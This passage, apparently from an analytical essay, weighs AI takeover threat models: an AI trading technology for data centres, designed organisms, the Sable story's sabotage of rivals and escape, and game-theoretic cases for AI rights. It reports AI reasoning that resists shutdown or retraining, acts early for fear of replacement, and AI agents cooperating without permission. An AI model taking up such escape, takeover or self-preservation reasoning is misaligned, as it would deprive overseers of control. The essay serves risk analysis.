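An AI might also trade technology for what it needs. Shulman suggested that AIs could offer to help governments that had fallen behind in the AI race catch up, in return for workers and for data centres that the AIs would control. Such a deal would not need a bank's approval. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies. Shulman replied that each government would worry that another might accept first, and that the AI could begin with benefits that were easy to verify.

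A government that hosted such an AI would have some protection, since it could cut off the electricity if the AI broke its promises. But the AI might be a better negotiator than any human politician. The AI would also have nothing valuable to offer unless its knowledge was well ahead of what the government could buy or steal elsewhere.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The first two premises also depend on how much an AI can work out without testing anything. Suppose it needs 100 rounds of experiments to develop a new technology, and each round takes a week because a laboratory has to make, deliver and test the samples. Development then takes almost two years, however fast the AI thinks. Running more tests at the same time shortens development only if it reduces the number of rounds.

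Production also takes time and money. A few vials sent by post would hold very little material for defeating armies. To make more, an AI would need laboratory space, equipment, permits and staff, which would make this another route that needs a large budget.

The usual reply is that the first batch could copy itself. Shulman notes that living things reproduce quickly without factories, so an AI that could design organisms to do what it wanted would avoid most of the cost of industry. He says this may be feasible, but he prefers to discuss methods that need fewer inventions because there is more doubt about whether this technology would work. C could be tiny if it did, but if the first design failed and the AI had to run a research programme, C would include the cost of the whole programme.

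Progress in biology since 2008 gives each side some support. Shulman points to AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein shapes very well without new experiments. However, AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists had spent decades measuring in laboratories, and we have no comparable data for molecular machines that nobody has built. Yudkowsky's AI also has to make its proteins work together as a system, which is harder than predicting their shapes.

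This objection applies less to the Sable story than to the 2008 example, because Sable spends years using ordinary computers, laboratories and robots before its breakthrough. But during those years it depends on people who might find out what it is doing.

The argument also depends on abilities that current AIs lack. In the book, Sable has a long-term memory like a person's and can think as a single mind across 200,000 GPUs. AI in Context left these abilities out of its video of the story and had Sable run as many separate copies, arguing that more capable versions of today's models might be dangerous enough without any breakthrough in their design. That may be true, but even the simpler Sable would have to carry out a long series of difficult crimes without a serious mistake.

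### Whether it could finish before anyone stopped it

Shulman thinks an AI would be most vulnerable early on, because the number of giant data centres is limited and their locations are known. He adds that, unlike human plotters, an AI in training has to do whatever its evaluators reward. If they ask for a plan to suppress an AI rebellion, it has to produce one that looks good to them. If they reward it for revealing evidence of a plot, training pushes it to reveal its own plot.

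In the same interview, Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five. He hoped that early AIs might not develop bad motives, or that developers would catch those motives and use the AIs' own work to correct them.

Four plausible premises may not make a conclusion probable. If each has an independent 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 24 percent. Five independent routes to takeover, each with a 24 percent chance of working, would raise the AI's chance of success to 75 percent. But the routes in these scenarios are not independent, because nearly all of them fail if people detect the AI early. If all five succeeded or failed together, the AI's chance would stay at 24 percent.

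Yudkowsky and Soares would object to this way of calculating. As SuperSummary explains, they present the details of Sable's plan as illustrations and predict only that humanity would lose. They compare the situation to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any person, where you can predict that it will win without knowing its moves. Shulman agrees that we can't foresee exactly what an AI would do, but says that if a takeover is likely, it shouldn't be very hard to sketch plausible ways for it to happen.

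In chess, unlike in a takeover, both players start with the same pieces. If Stockfish had to start with only a king and a few pawns, even a modest player would beat it. An AI that starts without money, weapons or legal rights is closer to that position, although the computers it runs on and the people who trust it may help it more than any of those would.

### Rivals with AIs of their own

An AI able to attempt any of this would probably not be the only one. Companies and governments would have other AIs, which could guard bank accounts, look for stolen weights and investigate unexplained use of computing power. Bostrom's standard for superpowers accounts for this by requiring the AI to exceed the rest of the world combined, including every other AI. An AI that would be overwhelming today might be ordinary in ten years. Even if rival AIs couldn't defeat it, they would raise the cost of any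 route that gave opponents time to respond.

In the Sable story, rivals become Sable's main worry within months of its escape. It corrupts other companies' training runs, creates scandals and introduces subtle faults into chips. But it can't reach some military laboratories whose networks aren't connected to the outside, so it considers ways to weaken humanity while preserving the technology it depends on. Rivals make the takeover harder, but they also make Sable more reckless. Shulman likewise thinks some AIs might act early because they expect a newer generation to replace them.

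States may also attack one another's AIs. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country trying to dominate the world through AI would face sabotage by its rivals, from cyberattacks on its training runs to physical attacks on its data centres. The rivals wouldn't need to know whether the AI was misaligned, since an AI that obeyed their enemy would frighten them too. This is a particular problem for the AIs in AI 2027 and in Shulman's scenario, which rely on governments building enormous numbers of data centres and robots in plain view. But fear of a rival's AI could also lead a government to give its own AI more control, if it believed it couldn't keep up otherwise.

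Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that well-behaved AIs would often fail to protect us from a dangerous one because attack can be easier than defence, the well-behaved AIs would be short of resources, and people might not trust them enough to let them act. For example, an AI that has to ask permission before it searches a company's computers is at a disadvantage against one that does not.

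The objection from rivals is weakest if the other AIs are on the same side. Shulman's scenario assumes that all of them want a takeover and act together when they see an opportunity, which is easiest to imagine if they are copies of one model. OpenAI's agents cooperated without permission in the Hugging Face incident, but AIs trained by competing companies might have different goals and little reason to trust one another.

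Shulman gave Patel a reason to expect few separate AIs. If AIs do most AI research, a company with twice the computing power can do that research twice as fast, so it makes sense for companies to pool their computers instead of training many separate models. Cheaper chips and widely available weights would make a larger number of separate AIs more likely.

Even a world with many independent AIs might not be safe for people. The AIs could respect one another's property and still take people's, just as human property law protects farmers but not their animals. Competition between AIs would prevent any one of them from taking over, but people would still need some way to keep their own rights.

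### Why trade might pay better

An AI that could take over might prefer not to. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to ask when an AI with human-level abilities would be better off trading with people. They argue that under present law, neither side has much reason to keep the peace. The company that made an AI owns it, and will want to switch it off or retrain it if a replacement's goals would overlap more with the company's, say by 80 percent instead of 40. The AI expects this and resists, which gives people more reason to attack it. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace.

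Threatening the AI with punishment would not help much, since it already expects to be switched off. Giving it a right not to be switched off would not help much either, because people could not credibly promise to respect that right as AIs grew more powerful. Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies do. A contract between an AI and a government not to destroy each other would not work, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. But people might give an AI some computing power in return for a cancer treatment, and then keep making deals with it. Each exchange would leave both sides better off, and a war would end all the later ones.

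If this argument is right, financial frictions could make a takeover more likely. Suppose that winning is worth V to the AI, a failed attempt is worth nothing, and peaceful trade is worth T. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the AI should attempt a takeover when pV is greater than T.

An example with invented numbers sets V at 100. With property and a bank account, the AI has a 15 percent chance of winning, so an attempt at takeover is worth 15. Trade is worth 20, so the AI trades. If a law then bars it from owning anything, it has less money and its chance of winning falls to 10 percent, which makes an attempt worth 10. But it can't earn much either, so trade is worth only 5, and the AI attempts a takeover. The law cuts the AI's chance of success by a third, but it also makes an attempt worth more to the AI than trade.

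The proposal could still fail if the AI later becomes more capable. If its chance of winning rises to 50 percent, an attempt is worth 50 by the same calculation, while trade is still worth 20. The AI then attacks even though it has full property rights, and it may have spent years building up money to attack with. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a conflict could start in many ways even with these rights in place.

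Critics of this approach also point out that an AI with property rights could still gain by stealing whenever it expected to get away with theft, as in Thompson's model. A strong AI might demand payment for keeping the peace. People might think it worth paying once, but the AI could demand another payment the following week.

Trade stays valuable only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect that they will for longer than many suppose, because of comparative advantage. Even if an AI is better than people at everything, each hour it spends on one job is an hour it can't spend on a more valuable one, so it can gain by paying people to do the first job. This is a sound argument for hiring people who already exist, but it doesn't rule out an AI deciding that the land and electricity people use would be worth more to it than their work.

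### What replaces money

In all these scenarios, something takes the place of a large budget. The AI that Yudkowsky described in 2008 spends almost nothing because it can design machines that work on the first try or soon after. Sable needs the equivalent of tens of millions of dollars a year, and makes up for the rest by being an outstanding hacker, con artist and biologist. The AIs in Shulman's main scenario may not have to invent weapons, but they need people to trust them with the world's armies and to miss every sign that this was a mistake.

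An AI that was neither highly capable nor specially trusted would be in much the same position as human plotters. It could fund an insurgency or bribe legislators, which would cost tens of millions to billions of dollars, but it would usually fail, as most human plotters have.

An AI's capability and people's trust in it can also partly replace each other. If people let an AI run their factories, it doesn't need to discover how to do without factories. Laws about bank accounts do little to prevent a takeover that depends on trust, since the people who trust the AI pay for what it uses. Limits on what the AI may control, and checks by people who could still switch it off, would help much more.

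### Where frictions could matter most

As an AI becomes more capable, the cheapest workable route to takeover costs less, and the AI can make money more easily. Financial frictions therefore matter only in a middle range of capability, where the AI could afford that route without them but not with them. To use made-up numbers, each step up in capability might cut the cost to a tenth and increase the money the AI could raise tenfold, while frictions always leave it with a thousandth of what it could otherwise have raised.

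| Step | Cheapest workable route | Money without frictions | Money with frictions | Effect of frictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 billion | $1 million | $1,000 | None, the AI is too poor anyway |
| 1 | $10 billion | $10 million | $10,000 | None, the AI is too poor anyway |
| 2 | $1 billion | $100 million | $100,000 | None, the AI is too poor anyway |
| 3 | $100 million | $1 billion | $1 million | They stop the takeover |
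| 4 | $10 million | $10 billion | $10 million | None, the AI can afford it |

Frictions delay the point at which the AI can afford a takeover by one and a half steps, from halfway between steps 2 and 3 to step 4. In general, if frictions divide the AI's money by F, and each step multiplies the ratio of its money to the cost of a takeover by R, the delay is log F / log R steps. Here F is 1,000 and R is 100, which gives 1.5.

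How much time this gives people depends on how fast AIs improve. They gain 18 months if each step takes a year and six months if each step takes four months. A more capable AI would probably also be better at getting around frictions, which would reduce F and shorten the delay.

An AI in this middle range might be able to earn money online, run a small organisation and break into poorly protected computers, but not invent molecular machines or win a government's trust. It would have many uses for money, such as renting chips after its developer cut it off, hiring helpers and keeping them quiet. Losing a bank account could leave it without a workable plan. The AIs of late 2026 have some of these abilities, but METR found that AIs could not make an unauthorised deployment highly robust, which suggests that early in the year they were still below this range or at its lower edge.

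AI could also pass through the middle range quickly. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says that probably about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at once in August 2025. It argues that the first AI able to take over with a million copies would arrive close in time to the first AI with a million copies running. An AI that already had those copies on its developer's machines would have less need for money to rent more machines.

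A short delay is useful only if people use it to prepare. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, from the same supplement, suggests requiring all laboratories that make DNA to check that they are not producing anything known to be dangerous, and greatly improving internet security. Such measures would still hinder an AI that had become rich.
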